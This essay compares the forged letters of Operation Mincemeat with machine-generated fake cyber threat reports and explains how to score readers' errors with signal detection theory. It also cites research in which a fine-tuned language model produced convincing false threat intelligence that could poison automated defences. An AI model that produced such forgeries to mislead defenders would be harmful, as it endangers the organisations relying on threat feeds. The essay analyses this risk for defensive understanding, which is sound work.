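# Wartime Deception, Operation Mincemeat and Machine-Written Threat Reports

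## What intelligence readers judge and how their errors are counted

Trained intelligence officers have accepted forged papers before, so readers of cyberattack reports may accept machine-written forgeries. In Operation Mincemeat in 1943, British officers planted forged letters on a corpse, and German intelligence judged the letters genuine. In 2021 Ranade, Piplai and colleagues reported in *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models* that ten security professionals were as likely to believe machine-generated descriptions of cyber threats as authentic ones.

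The analogy probably has some merit, but "accepting a forgery" can mean several different mistakes, so a count of accepted forgeries is a weaker measure of a reader's skill than it seems.

### The assessor and the threat hunter

A military intelligence assessor in 1943 received captured papers, agents' messages, intercepted radio traffic and prisoners' statements that others had collected, and had to decide what they were, whether to believe them and what to tell commanders. The Germans kept collection and assessment largely apart. Britain's Security Service (1944), in a manual for Allied counter-intelligence officers in the field, explained that the Abwehr, the German armed forces' secret service, existed mainly to collect information rather than evaluate it. The Security Service thought little of the Abwehr's spies and rather more of its humbler work. One Abwehr section ran what amounted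 to a press-cutting service on the newspapers of the Americas, which was valuable because the cuttings reached headquarters quickly.

Captured documents took a similar route upwards. According to an account in Lone Sentry's *WWII Tactical and Technical Trends*, German divisional intelligence studied them first and then forwarded them to the army staff. In the case it describes, the documents were sent up without the name of the prisoner who had carried them, so the next reader lacked part of their provenance, the record of where they came from and who had handled them. The US War Department's *German Operational Intelligence* (1946) reports that German field orders stressed the quick evaluation of enemy papers, but ranks the Germans' actual document work, like their interrogation, below the Allies'.

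A threat hunter is a security professional who reads threat reports and searches an organisation's systems for signs of the attacks they describe. Maxam and Davis (2024) interviewed eleven threat hunters at the US Department of Homeland Security for *An Interview Study on Third-Party Cyber Threat Hunting Processes*. The paper compares ordinary network security to guards at a camp's gate, and hunters to a patrol inside the fence. Hunters assume that an intruder has already got in, even though no alarm has gone off. A team agrees the scope with the network's owner, gathers intelligence, and then usually spends one to four weeks on site. Some members look by hand for behaviour unusual for the network, while others work through alerts that their tools raise on known traces. Their information comes from a supporting intelligence team, news and social media, open repositories, and classified or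 paid feeds. One hunter described loading indicators "from all the threat intelligence providers", so hunters may not read each provider's material closely.

Hunters can also use reports they only half believe. *Fuzzy to Clear* (2024) describes their work as testing hypotheses drawn from system logs and threat intelligence, so a report can prompt a search without anyone first deciding whether it is genuine. But an empty search is weak evidence against the report, since a real attack may have hit someone else.

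### What a threat report contains, and who reads it

Threat reports are written accounts of a cyberattack, an attacker or a software flaw. The field calls this material cyber threat intelligence, or CTI. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016) describes threat reports as mostly prose documents covering attackers, their methods and the systems and information they target.

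*A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how defenders produce such intelligence, gives an example of the raw material. An employee opens a PDF attached to an email. A hidden script fetches malicious software, which contacts the attacker's server, scans the internal network, breaks into a database through a known flaw and sends out gigabytes of data. An analyst writing this up would describe the attack, name the flaw, remove whatever identifies the victim and list the indicators of compromise, which are checkable traces of an attack such as the fingerprint of the malicious file or the network address of the attacker's server.

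Some indicators stay useful longer than others. In *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence*, Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues (2023) point out that a file fingerprint matches only one exact file, so an attacker can defeat it by recompiling the code. An attacker's working habits are much harder to change, but also harder for the defender to identify. Paine and colleagues add that an indicator is not much use without context, because a defender needs to know which attacker it belongs to and when it was last seen before deciding whether to log, monitor or block it.

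Many readers of threat intelligence are machines. In January 2023 one open intelligence community, AlienVault, held about 65 million domain names and 5.5 million file fingerprints, far more than any staff could review. Paine and colleagues see real advantage in security systems that take in indicators and deploy them automatically, provided the operator weighs how far to trust each feed. Ranade and colleagues worried about software that goes further, extracting facts from the prose of reports and storing them in a database that other defensive systems use. A forged report might then do damage even if it persuaded no person.

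### Four questions about one text

A reader can ask whether a machine wrote a text (authorship), whether the text is what it purports to be (authenticity), whether its contents are true (truth), and whether anyone should act on it (action). People often confuse these questions, partly because "fake" can mean machine-written, inauthentic or false.

Language models have made authorship a practical question. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It writes by starting from the text it is given and repeatedly predicting what follows. Prediction alone favours a plausible continuation, whether or not it is true.

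Ranade and colleagues took GPT-2, an early model that is weak by current standards, trained it further on security writing, and gave it the opening "APT41 is a state sponsored espionage group". The continuation illustrates all four questions. A machine wrote it, and it was not an authentic threat report because no analyst had investigated anything. It was partly true, since it called the group Russian when it is Chinese, but some of its later claims were correct. Whether it is a sound basis for action depends on the reader. The wrong nationality matters little to a defender choosing what to search for if the methods described are right, but it matters a lot to a government choosing whom to accuse.

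Acting on false information can be sensible. In December 2025, after a minor earthquake in England, a social media account posted an AI-generated picture of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, halted trains until it had inspected the bridge, and 32 services ran late. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) reasonably present the incident as a warning about misclassified images. Still, given what Network Rail knew, stopping the trains looks like the right decision, because a possible bridge collapse mattered more than some delays.

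The opposite combination, a machine-written text with no intent to deceive, is now ordinary. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) lists honest uses of language models in threat intelligence, from translating and summarising foreign news to drafting the reports themselves. These drafts can contain errors. When Vasan and colleagues gave three recent models the evidence from real malware and replayed attacks, the models recovered only a fraction of the indicators and had trouble tying each claim to the evidence. If an analyst published that output unchecked, the report would be authentic but inaccurate.

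Accurate threat intelligence can also become outdated. A network address that an attacker used last month may belong to somebody harmless today. Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, describe the underlying evidence as fragmented, crowdsourced and unstable over time.

Official practice already separates most of these questions. Johnson and colleagues tell an organisation to check first whether an alert came from a trusted source, and to seek independent confirmation if it did not. Before acting, the organisation should check that the information is correct and relevant, and compare the risk of using it with the risk of ignoring it. Ordinary readers separate these questions less carefully. *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants responded more favourably to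 human-made posts than to AI-generated ones, whether the human-made posts were real or fake.

The German officers of 1943 had to judge whether the letters were authentic, whether their contents were true and how to act on them, not whether a machine had written them. Ranade and colleagues asked participants to label each text "true" or "fake" and scored every generated text as fake, even when it contained correct sentences. An error on that test may therefore not be the same kind of error the Germans made.

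### Counting the errors

Whatever the question, a reader can make two kinds of error: false acceptance, which is judging a fabricated item genuine, and false rejection, which is judging a genuine item fabricated. False rejection gets far less attention, although a defender who dismisses a real warning leaves the vulnerability unfixed. A reader can reduce either kind of error by committing more of the other. For example, a reader who rejects everything never accepts a forgery, but is useless because they also reject every genuine item.

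Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, handles this by giving a reader two scores. It supposes that each item arouses some amount of suspicion, that fabricated items arouse more on average, and that the reader calls an item fabricated once suspicion passes a personal threshold. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average suspicion that fabricated and genuine items arouse. Response bias, written c, is the position of the threshold. Let H be the share of fabricated items that the reader calls fabricated, and F the share of genuine items that the reader calls fabricated. Then:

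d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of zero means the reader performs at chance. A positive c means the reader tends to answer "genuine", and a negative c means the reader tends to answer "fabricated".

Suppose that two readers, Anna and Ben, each judge 100 fabricated and 100 genuine reports. Both accept 80 of the fabricated ones.

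| | Fabricated reports accepted | Genuine reports rejected | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Ben | 80 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 1.21 | 1.45 |

Anna and Ben both miss four forgeries in five, but for different reasons. Anna calls a fifth of all reports fabricated, whether they are forged or genuine, so her judgments are no better than chance. Ben rarely calls a report fabricated, but he is usually right when he does. If the theory's bell curves hold, Ben would pick out the forgery about 80 per cent of the time when shown one forged and one genuine report side by side, while Anna would do so 50 per cent of the time. Ben requires too much evidence before he calls a report forged, and he could improve simply by requiring less. Anna needs to learn how to tell forged reports from genuine ones, or to be given better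 evidence than the text.

Neither score depends on the base rate, the share of all incoming items that are fabricated, because H and F each come from one class of item. In a small sample, a reader may reject no genuine reports, which makes F zero and z(F) infinite. Researchers therefore commonly add 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the number of reports, so a reader who rejects none of 20 genuine reports has an F of 0.5/21, or about 0.02.

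Kamali and colleagues measured discrimination and response bias separately when they had 32 US intelligence analysts sort real from AI-generated images before and after half an hour of training. Discrimination rose by 0.36, while the change in response bias was small enough to be chance. A rise in detected fakes alone would have been less encouraging, since a lecture full of forgeries could easily have taught the analysts to distrust everything. Kamali and colleagues also discuss an earlier study in which training raised accuracy on generated faces by nearly 20 percentage points but lowered it on real faces by 5.

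### What each kind of evidence can show

Nobody can compute these scores for German intelligence in 1943, because that would take a full list of the fabricated items that reached its officers, along with their verdicts on the genuine ones. A well-documented wartime case can show that readers accepted a particular forgery and sometimes, where the assessors' own papers survive, what they checked and how they reasoned, but a single case cannot establish a rate. Scholars can calculate success rates from collections of recorded deceptions, but these rates are somewhat misleading because the records omit deceptions that nobody uncovered. Most of the genuine reports that wary officers discarded have also been lost.

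Experimenters know the right answers in advance, so they can measure both kinds of error, but their tests are less realistic. Ranade and colleagues barred participants from using search engines, so their experiment measured judgement from reading alone. In an article for The Conversation, the same researchers conceded that examples like theirs can be fact-checked. GPT-4o scored 91 per cent on a cybersecurity knowledge test on which human experts averaged 72, but *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) holds that such scores are no reliable guide to performance in operational work. The same caution applies to laboratory results for human readers.

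Tests of detection software measure only how well it identifies authorship. They can use the same arithmetic, as *Represented but misread* (2026) does when it scores language models as readers of human and AI texts. But even a perfect detector would flag an honest analyst's machine-drafted report and pass a letter that a British officer forged by hand.

Incidents from actual use are more realistic than experiments, and they can show what an organisation did with false information and what harm resulted, as with the trains at Lancaster. But we learn of them only when somebody notices and reports them, and hardly anyone writes up a forged report that a defender glanced at and deleted.

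## Operation Mincemeat and how German intelligence accepted the letters

In April 1943 British intelligence officers dressed a dead man as a Royal Marine, fastened a briefcase of misleading letters to him and had a submarine put him into the sea off southern Spain. The Allies' real target was Sicily, but according to the letters they were about to land in Greece and somewhere in the western Mediterranean, and would only pretend to threaten Sicily. German intelligence had the contents eight days after a fisherman found the body, and three days later the German army's chief analyst of the western Allies declared the letters genuine.

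Several people before him could have detected the deception, including two Spanish doctors and the Abwehr's men in Spain. Each looked at one part of the story and trusted the rest, and the British had arranged much of what they saw.

### Hiding the Sicily landing

The Allies agreed at the Casablanca Conference in January 1943 to invade Sicily no later than July. The choice was so obvious that Churchill reputedly said "everyone but a bloody fool" would know it, and the planners feared that the Germans would notice the build-up of ships and troops. But Hitler was already worried about the Balkans, which supplied German industry with copper, bauxite, chrome and oil, so British planners could exploit this fear.

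Mincemeat supplied the documents for Operation Barclay, the overall deception scheme. The British invented a Twelfth Army of twelve divisions, gave it a headquarters in Cairo and sent out false radio traffic from there. They held manoeuvres in Syria with dummy tanks, recruited Greek interpreters and stocked up on Greek maps and currency. The command post in Tunis that was preparing the real invasion used landlines where it could, to limit its radio traffic. In Greece, British agents and local partisans attacked roads and railways as if to prepare for a landing. A German officer who doubted the letters could find what seemed to be independent support in these other signs.

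The idea of planting papers on a corpse had appeared in 1939 as item 28 in a memo of suggestions from Rear Admiral John Godfrey, the director of naval intelligence. His assistant Ian Fleming probably drafted the memo, which credited the idea to a novel by Basil Thomson. In late 1942 Charles Cholmondeley, an air force officer working for the Security Service, proposed his own version. The Twenty Committee, which ran Britain's double agents, thought his plan unworkable but promising, and assigned Ewen Montagu, a barrister in naval intelligence, to help him improve it. An air crash off Cádiz in September 1942 had already shown the British that some papers reaching the Spanish authorities went on to the Germans.

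The planners needed a body that would pass as a crash victim. Montagu asked the pathologist Sir Bernard Spilsbury what a Spanish doctor would look for, and learned that people who crash into the sea often die of shock, so the lungs need not be full of water. In Zabecki's (2023) account, *Operation Mincemeat*, Spilsbury added that only a pathologist of his own experience could detect the truth, "and there aren't any in Spain". In January a London coroner, Bentley Purchase, offered the body of Glyndwr Michael, a homeless Welshman who had died after eating rat poison. Purchase thought that nobody would find the small trace of poison in a corpse that had apparently spent days in the sea. Montagu was betting that there would be no first-rate post-mortem, which would have exposed the deception.

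### Major Martin and his letters

Michael became Captain (Acting Major) William Martin of the Royal Marines. An acting major was senior enough to carry secret papers but not so prominent that a stranger would expect to have heard of him. The Marines already had several Martins of about that rank, and they came under the Admiralty, so Montagu's own department would receive any enquiry about the death.

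Montagu and Cholmondeley filled the dead man's pockets with evidence of an invented private life. He carried a photograph of a fiancée called Pam (in reality an MI5 clerk), two love letters, a receipt for an engagement ring costing £53 10s 6d, a pompous letter from his father and a demand from Lloyds Bank over an overdraft of £79 19s 2d. Theatre tickets and a bill from his club placed him in London from 18 to 24 April, although the body had left London on the 17th. To make the uniform and identity cards look used, Cholmondeley wore the uniform and Montagu spent weeks rubbing the cards on his trousers. The man was obviously dead in photographs of the corpse, so they photographed a living officer who resembled him.

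Anyone who compared these items would have found that they agreed with one another, but this was very weak evidence because the same small group had chosen them all.

Montagu set three conditions for the main letter. It should identify the false target clearly but casually. It should name Sicily and one other place as cover targets, places the Allies would pretend to attack to draw attention from the real ones. And it should be the kind of private correspondence nobody would normally send by diplomatic courier or coded signal, which would explain why an officer had it in his bag.

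Montagu had two reasons for the second condition, despite the apparent risk of putting the word "Sicily" in front of the Germans. He reasoned that if they saw through the letter, they would ask what it was hiding, and Sicily would be a less obvious answer if the letter had already mentioned it. He also hoped that if a true report of the Sicily plan leaked, the Germans would take it for part of the cover story. The letter was therefore meant to make them dismiss accurate warnings as well as believe a false plan.

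After several drafts failed to sound natural, someone suggested that the supposed author, Lieutenant General Sir Archibald Nye, vice chief of the Imperial General Staff, write the letter himself. Nye addressed it to General Sir Harold Alexander, who commanded the Allied armies in Tunisia. He discussed the unwanted American habit of giving Purple Hearts to British soldiers and a new commander for the Brigade of Guards. Between these topics, he wrote that the Germans had strengthened their defences in Greece and Crete, so the chiefs of staff would reinforce the two divisions due to land at Kalamata and Cape Araxos, both in the Peloponnese. The letters also used "Husky", the real code name for the Sicily landing, as the name of the Greek operation.

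In the terms used earlier for threat reports, the letter was false and it was a plant, but the general who appeared to have written it really had. An expert on British staff correspondence would therefore have found nothing wrong with its manner.

A second letter, from Vice-Admiral Lord Louis Mountbatten to the naval commander in the Mediterranean, introduced Martin as an expert in amphibious warfare, on loan until the assault was over. Montagu put a laboured joke about sardines into it, hoping the Germans would think of Sardinia. In a third letter, Mountbatten asked General Eisenhower to write a foreword to a pamphlet. The British included this letter mainly to justify a briefcase, since Montagu worried that Catholic scruples might stop the Spaniards from searching the dead man's pockets. Before sealing the letters, the British placed a single black eyelash inside, which would probably fall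 out if anyone opened them.

The British chose the letters' route as carefully as their wording. They picked the town of Huelva partly because the currents were right and partly because of two men who lived there. Adolf Clauss, an energetic Abwehr agent and the son of the German consul, had good contacts among Spanish officials. Montagu could also rely on Francis Haselden, the British vice-consul.

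The National WWII Museum's *Secret Agents, Secret Armies* mentions that even the planners had recurring doubts. Colonel John Bevan, who coordinated British deception, warned Churchill that the Spaniards might hand back the papers unread. Churchill answered that they would then have to "get the body back and give it another swim". Eisenhower gave the final consent, and the submarine *Seraph* released the body before dawn on 30 April.

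### From the beach to Berlin

A fisherman found Martin at about half past nine that morning. Soldiers took the body to Huelva, where a naval judge took charge of it. At noon on 1 May two Spanish doctors began a post-mortem with Haselden in the room. This was the only medical check, and it could have ended the operation, because the man had been dead for three months. Haselden remarked on the heat and the smell and suggested that they stop for lunch. The doctors agreed, and certified that Major Martin had died by "asphyxiation through immersion in the sea". No German examined the body before it was buried in Huelva the next day with full military honours.

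The Germans had what looked like a second source. For several days Haselden and Alan Hillgarth, the naval attaché in Madrid, exchanged scripted cables about how urgently Britain wanted the briefcase back, using a code the British knew the Germans had broken. Intercepted messages are normally good corroboration, since people who think they are speaking privately have little reason to lie, but the people who had written Martin's papers had also arranged these cables.

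The British could not control the Spanish navy, which kept the briefcase and refused to give it to Clauss. On 5 May the navy sent the case to its headquarters at San Fernando, near Cádiz. German sympathisers there photographed the contents but did not open the letters. The case went on to Madrid, where Karl-Erich Kühlenthal, one of the Abwehr's most senior men in Spain, asked the head of the service, Admiral Wilhelm Canaris, to intervene personally.

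The Spaniards wound each damp letter tightly around a thin probe and drew it out through a gap in the envelope, leaving the wax seal whole. They dried and photographed the letters, soaked them in salt water for a day and slid them back, without the eyelash the British had enclosed to detect tampering. The Germans received the information on 8 May, and Kühlenthal carried it to Germany himself. The Abwehr's difficulty in getting the letters may have made them more convincing, since an obvious plant would have been easier to obtain.

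Ben Macintyre's history *Operation Mincemeat* (2010) describes how the Germans handled the letters, in a passage that Far Outliers' *Nazi Intelligence Failure in 1943?* (2026) reprints. They had the originals for only one hour, far too short for laboratory tests on the paper or ink. A senior Abwehr officer personally inspected the resealed envelopes before they went back to the British on 11 May, looking for signs that would tell the British someone had read their mail. The Germans therefore seem to have examined the Spaniards' resealing more closely than the letters themselves.

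### Von Roenne's assessment

Lieutenant Colonel Alexis, Baron von Roenne, ran Foreign Armies West, the German army's branch for assessing British and American forces. He signed the first full assessment on 11 May and sent it to the operations staff of the OKW, the high command of the German armed forces. *The Italo-German Alliance*, a chapter of the US Army's official history hosted on ibiblio, cites a Foreign Armies West memorandum dated two days earlier, 9 May, among its evidence that the Germans believed the planted letters.

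Von Roenne's paper repeated nearly everything Montagu had wanted the Germans to believe. He reported that landings were planned at Kalamata and Cape Araxos under the name Husky. Nye's letter named no target in the west, but von Roenne took the sardine joke as a reference to Sardinia and treated Sicily as the cover target. He thought Mountbatten's request to have Martin back afterwards supported this reading, because it suggested a small commando-style operation against an island.

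Von Roenne did compare the letters with outside information in one place. He knew that two brigades of the 56th Division, supposedly bound for Kalamata, were still fighting in Tunisia. A suspicious reader might have asked why the British would choose a division that was still in combat. Having already accepted the letters, von Roenne instead used the fact to estimate the timing of the attack. He reasoned that the troops would have to rest and embark first, which gave Germany at least two or three weeks to reinforce Greece.

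He also asked whether the British knew that the Germans had seen the letters, because they might then change their plans. He thought they probably did not know, since an English consul had been present when Spanish officials examined the papers. He proposed that Germany deceive the British in return by appearing increasingly worried about Sicily, so that they would believe their secret was safe. He does not seem to have considered as carefully whether the British had wanted the letters found.

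The paper described the circumstances of the discovery, together with the form and contents of the letters, as "absolutely convincing proof" that the letters were reliable. Its writer knew least about the circumstances. His account of them came from the Madrid Abwehr, which had it from Clauss, and a report of a further meeting with a contact on 10 May had not yet reached Berlin. Nobody had made additional checks. The form and contents were better evidence, but only that a British general had written the letter, which was true even though the letter was part of the deception.

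Macintyre finds this lapse strange, because Foreign Armies West usually distrusted the Abwehr and wanted its reports confirmed by something more tangible. Von Roenne's job was to evaluate what the Abwehr collected, but he endorsed its story without testing it.

### Whether von Roenne believed it

The men who passed the letters upwards had reasons to hope they were genuine. Macintyre argues that Clauss's reputation was at stake, and that Kühlenthal, who had Jewish ancestry and worked for a regime that was murdering Jews, was safer with each success. Godfrey called this sort of willing belief "wishfulness".

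Von Roenne loathed Hitler and wanted to undermine the Nazi war effort, and Macintyre suggests that he may have recognised the letters as false and passed them on for that reason. This would explain why a cautious analyst suddenly wrote with complete certainty about papers he had hardly been able to check.

Von Roenne may have only pretended to believe the letters, though the evidence Far Outliers reprints is thin. There is a motive and an uncharacteristic lapse, but no document or witness to show what he privately thought. The lapse may have been innocent, since careful people sometimes get carried away, especially by a dramatic find that agrees with what their superiors already believe. The CIA's *Review Bodyguard of Lies*, which reviews a popular history of wartime deception, calls von Roenne able and treats his story as an example of deception and self-deception. It also reports that British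 sources thought accounts of the German conspirators' role in Allied deception were greatly exaggerated, although that does not rule out one officer acting on his own.

Whether von Roenne was sincere affects what we can learn from the case about expert readers. If he was, an experienced analyst accepted planted letters on poor evidence. If he was lying, the best-placed expert in Berlin may have spotted the plant at once, and the failure lay with a high command that depended so heavily on his word. In either case, Hitler believed the letters.

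### Who expected Sicily

On 14 May, three days after von Roenne signed his paper, Hitler cited the letters to dispute Mussolini's view that Sicily was in the greatest danger. Mussolini had given that view to Grand Admiral Karl Dönitz, the commander of the German navy, who had just visited Rome. *The Trip of the Commander in Chief, Navy, to Rome* preserves the minutes of the visit and of Dönitz's report to Hitler. Mussolini had pointed out that British newspapers kept repeating how much shipping the Allies would save with free passage through the Mediterranean. Hitler said that the "discovered Anglo-Saxon order" confirmed the assumption that the attacks would fall mainly on Sardinia and the Peloponnese.

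Hitler expected a landing in Greece or the Balkans before the letters arrived, and the letters confirmed his belief. The US Army history calls his reasons sound. The region mattered more to the German economy than Italy did, its people were friendly to the Allies, and a landing there would add to the pressure from the Russians while keeping them out. The OKW had also noticed New Zealand troops returning to the Middle East after the fall of Tunis, and wrongly guessed that the whole British Eighth Army would follow them.

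Mussolini was right about Sicily, but at other times that May he expected a landing in France or the Balkans. Field Marshal Albert Kesselring, the German commander in Italy, had better grounds for his forecast. He used air photographs to study where the Allies had put their divisions and landing craft. Photographs of ships can mislead too, but a fleet of landing craft is much harder to fake than a letter. He also assumed that the Allies would not land beyond the range of their own fighters. He ranked Sicily as the most likely target and Sardinia second.

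Others expected the Allies to attack Sardinia for reasons unrelated to the letters. The Italian naval staff told Dönitz that the enemy would need up to four weeks to clear the minefields between Sicily and Africa, so Sardinia would come first and Sicily some time after 22 June. One of Dönitz's admirals thought Sardinia more likely because its defences were weaker. A person's guess about the target therefore doesn't show whether he believed the letters. Mussolini and Kesselring expected the Allies to land somewhere other than where the letters indicated, but the minutes contain no sign that either man thought the letters were a plant.

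The letters did not settle the matter for long. According to the US Army history's chapter on the invasion plans, German intelligence still could not decide at the end of June whether the Allies would attack the Balkans, Sicily, Sardinia or some combination. By then, some Axis commanders found the signs of an attack on Sicily unmistakable.

### How the British knew

Deceivers need to know whether the target has believed them, and the British found this out in stages. When the letters returned to London, examiners found that the eyelash was gone and that the paper's fibres were damaged from being folded more than once. As the wet sheets dried, they curled into the tight roll the Spaniards had made to pull them out. The British now knew that somebody had opened the letters, but not what that person thought of them.

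To protect the story, the British sent Haselden another cable in the code the Germans could read, reporting that the envelopes had come back unopened. Hillgarth let the same news slip to Spaniards who sympathised with Germany.

The British learned that the Germans believed the letters by decrypting German messages at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. On 14 May the codebreakers read a message, sent two days earlier, warning of an invasion in the Balkans with a feint against the Dodecanese, the islands Nye had named as the cover target for Greece. A British officer cabled Churchill, who was in the United States: "Mincemeat swallowed rod, line and sinker by the right people". A week later the codebreakers read an order sending the 1st Panzer Division from France to Salonika in northern Greece. The British could thus see the letters' effect in German orders, which was more than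 most deceivers could hope for. They kept the story going, and on 4 June *The Times* printed Major Martin's name in a list of casualties.

Montagu could not tell the public most of this. In 1950 Duff Cooper, a former cabinet minister who knew about the operation, published a novel with a very similar plot, and the security services decided that an approved account would do less harm than rumour. Montagu wrote *The Man Who Never Was* (1953) over a weekend. The censors did not allow him to mention the codebreaking, and he took care to hide Britain's organised programme of deception, so Mincemeat appeared to be a wild, one-off caper. Readers learned about the letters but not about the false army that supported them or the decrypts that showed they were working. This probably encouraged the idea that a clever forgery had fooled the Germans by itself.

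Some accounts also repeat smaller errors. The US Army history describes the body as that of a serviceman who died of pneumonia, and Zabecki repeats a story that Michael's family gave its consent. Purchase had been looking for a body that no relatives would claim, and an amateur historian, Roger Morgan, identified Michael from public records only in 1996. Macintyre and the academic Denis Smyth each published a fuller history in 2010. The historian M. R. D. Foot reports in *Body of Evidence* that Macintyre had Montagu's private papers, and that Smyth did not have them but used the archives of the Special Operations Executive, Britain's wartime sabotage service.

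### How much difference the letters made

On 12 May the OKW ordered that measures in Sardinia and the Peloponnese take priority over all others. By the end of June, German strength on Sardinia had doubled to 10,000 men, and torpedo boats had left Sicily for the Greek islands. By Macintyre's count, seven German divisions moved to Greece, raising the total there to eight, and ten moved to the Balkans, raising the total there to eighteen.

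The Allies landed in Sicily on the night of 9 July, and the invasion went much better than they had feared. Macintyre reports that the British expected 10,000 killed and wounded in the first week and suffered about a seventh of that. The navy expected to lose 300 ships and lost 12. The planners had allowed 90 days for the campaign, and it took 38.

These figures compare the result with a forecast that may have been too pessimistic. To be safe, Allied planners had assumed that the Italians would resist strenuously. ibiblio's *The Axis Situation*, the Army history's chapter on the defenders, describes Italian units on Sicily with old weapons, little transport and low morale, and reports that the Allies had just overestimated the garrison of Pantelleria, a smaller island nearby. Sicily might have fallen quickly even without the deception. Macintyre himself says the deception's exact effect is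 impossible to calculate.

Germany reinforced Sicily too, although a common version of the story has reinforcements going only to Greece and Sardinia. After the fall of Tunisia, the Germans formed troops stranded on the island into what became the 15th Panzer Grenadier Division. The loss of Pantelleria on 11 June prompted Hitler to order reinforcements for both Sicily and Sardinia, a month after von Roenne had dismissed Sicily as a cover target. The Hermann Göring Division crossed from the mainland later that month. The 15th had rehearsed on the map against a landing around Gela, where American troops came ashore in July, but most of the division had moved west by then.

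ibiblio's chapter puts the German units on Sicily at some 30,000 men. General Alexander, the supposed recipient of Nye's letter, gave about 50,000 in his official despatch, which The London Gazette (1948) printed, and the difference may come from which supporting troops each figure includes. More Germans arrived once the fighting had begun. bpb's *Kampf um Sizilien vom 10. Juli bis 17. August 1943*, a map that the German armed forces' centre for military history made and Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education hosts, shows parts of the 1st Parachute Division on the island from 12 July and parts of the 29th Panzer Grenadier Division from 15 July. With these reinforcements, Alexander's total rises to 90,000. The Past's *The corpse that fooled Hitler* claims that Mincemeat sent several German units away from Sicily. That is true of the torpedo boats, but the German ground force there was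 growing.

Alexander's account damages the stronger claims for Mincemeat. Before the invasion, his staff had expected two more German divisions and three more Italian ones on Sicily. Both German divisions came, but only one of the Italian ones did. The garrison was therefore weaker than he had allowed for, but his forecast of German reinforcements was correct.

It is more defensible to claim that Germany could have sent more troops but did not. ibiblio's chapter takes this view and considers the Allies right to credit their cover plan. But there were other reasons. Hitler had offered Mussolini five divisions on 10 or 11 May, but Mussolini accepted only three. His chief of staff, General Vittorio Ambrosio, feared that German troops would take control of Italy and persuaded him to turn down the full offer. Sicily was also hard to supply because bombing had stopped its railways, and it had food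 and fuel for only about a week. The historian Jon Latimer points to Hitler's distrust of the Italians and his reluctance to risk German soldiers beside an ally that might surrender. By 22 May the OKW had a plan to occupy northern Italy if Italy surrendered.

Michael Howard, another historian, thought Mincemeat was perhaps the war's most successful single deception, but judged that Mincemeat and Barclay together affected the Sicilian campaign less than Hitler's "congenital obsession with the Balkans" did. HistoryNet's reviewer of Smyth's book, *Deathly Deception* (2010), goes further, arguing that Germany had to guard southern France, the islands and Greece anyway and would have deployed its troops the same way without the letters. This seems too strong. The reviewer also gives the letters' false targets as southern France or Greece, leaving out Sardinia, where the German garrison doubled.

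In *Deathly Deception*, MacDowall (2011) presents Smyth's reply that a good deception exploits what the enemy already believes. On this view, Mincemeat worked because Hitler already feared for the Balkans, so his fear cannot be proof that the operation was unnecessary. That is a fair answer to the charge that the letters were pointless, but it does not show how much they added. HistoryNet quotes Smyth's admission that Hitler's own inclination makes the effect "impossible to quantify".

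The wording of the German orders is probably the best evidence that the letters influenced them. Hitler had long feared for the Balkans, especially their mines and oil. But the order of 12 May singled out Sardinia and the Peloponnese, at the southern end of Greece, which were the two places von Roenne had taken from the letters the day before. The Germans might have reinforced Greece anyway, but it is harder to believe that they chose those two places that week by chance.

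The cover story may have continued to influence the Germans after the invasion of Sicily began. Four hours into the invasion, German aircraft were leaving the island to reinforce Sardinia. Hitler still expected a Balkan landing, and in late July he sent Field Marshal Erwin Rommel to Salonika to prepare for it. Smyth believes that this expectation also contributed to Hitler's decision on 13 July to halt the offensive at Kursk, in Russia, because he wanted troops free to meet the second landing. The Soviet army's resistance was another reason, and Hitler had worried about the Balkans for so long that he may have believed Sicily was a feint even without the letters.

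## Other wartime papers and messages, accepted and rejected

Mincemeat is famous because it worked, so it is weak evidence of how often wartime readers misjudged what they read. Other cases from the war are more useful, especially those in which intelligence officers rejected genuine papers. The German services that accepted Major Martin's letters in May 1943 had dismissed genuine papers from a real air crash off the same coast the previous autumn. The British, though skilled at planting false messages, believed false German ones for more than a year and a half.

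### Real papers from a crash off Cádiz

In September 1942 an aircraft flying from Britain to Gibraltar crashed off Cádiz, killing everyone aboard. Two of the dead were carrying important papers. One of them, the courier Paymaster-Lieutenant James Hadden Turner, had a letter from the American general Mark Clark to the governor of Gibraltar. It revealed that Eisenhower would reach Gibraltar on the eve of the "target date" of 4 November for Operation Torch, the Allied landings in French North Africa. Turner's body washed ashore near Tarifa. The Spaniards returned it with the letter still on it, and British technicians concluded that nobody had opened the envelope.

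The other man was a French agent with a notebook, which the Germans did copy but decided was disinformation. According to Macintyre's history, the agent's papers referred only vaguely to attacks in North Africa, so believing them would not have given the Germans the date or the beaches. But the papers were genuine, and the Allies landed in North Africa on 8 November.

The Germans never read Clark's letter, so the notebook is the more useful comparison with Mincemeat. Both the notebook and the Mincemeat papers came from a dead man in the sea off southern Spain, and both reached the Germans as copies. The Germans rejected the notebook, which was genuine, and accepted the false Mincemeat papers. We don't know who judged the notebook or why they rejected it, so we shouldn't assume that the same officers changed their minds. Still, the way the papers arrived clearly didn't help the Germans tell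 genuine papers from planted ones.

### The false map at Alam el Halfa

A few weeks before that crash, the British had planted a map in the Egyptian desert. Field Marshal Rommel was about to attack the Eighth Army near El Alamein, and the British wanted him to run into their prepared defences on the Alam el Halfa ridge. In the popular version of the story, the Germans found a map of British minefields on a corpse in a blown-up scout car.

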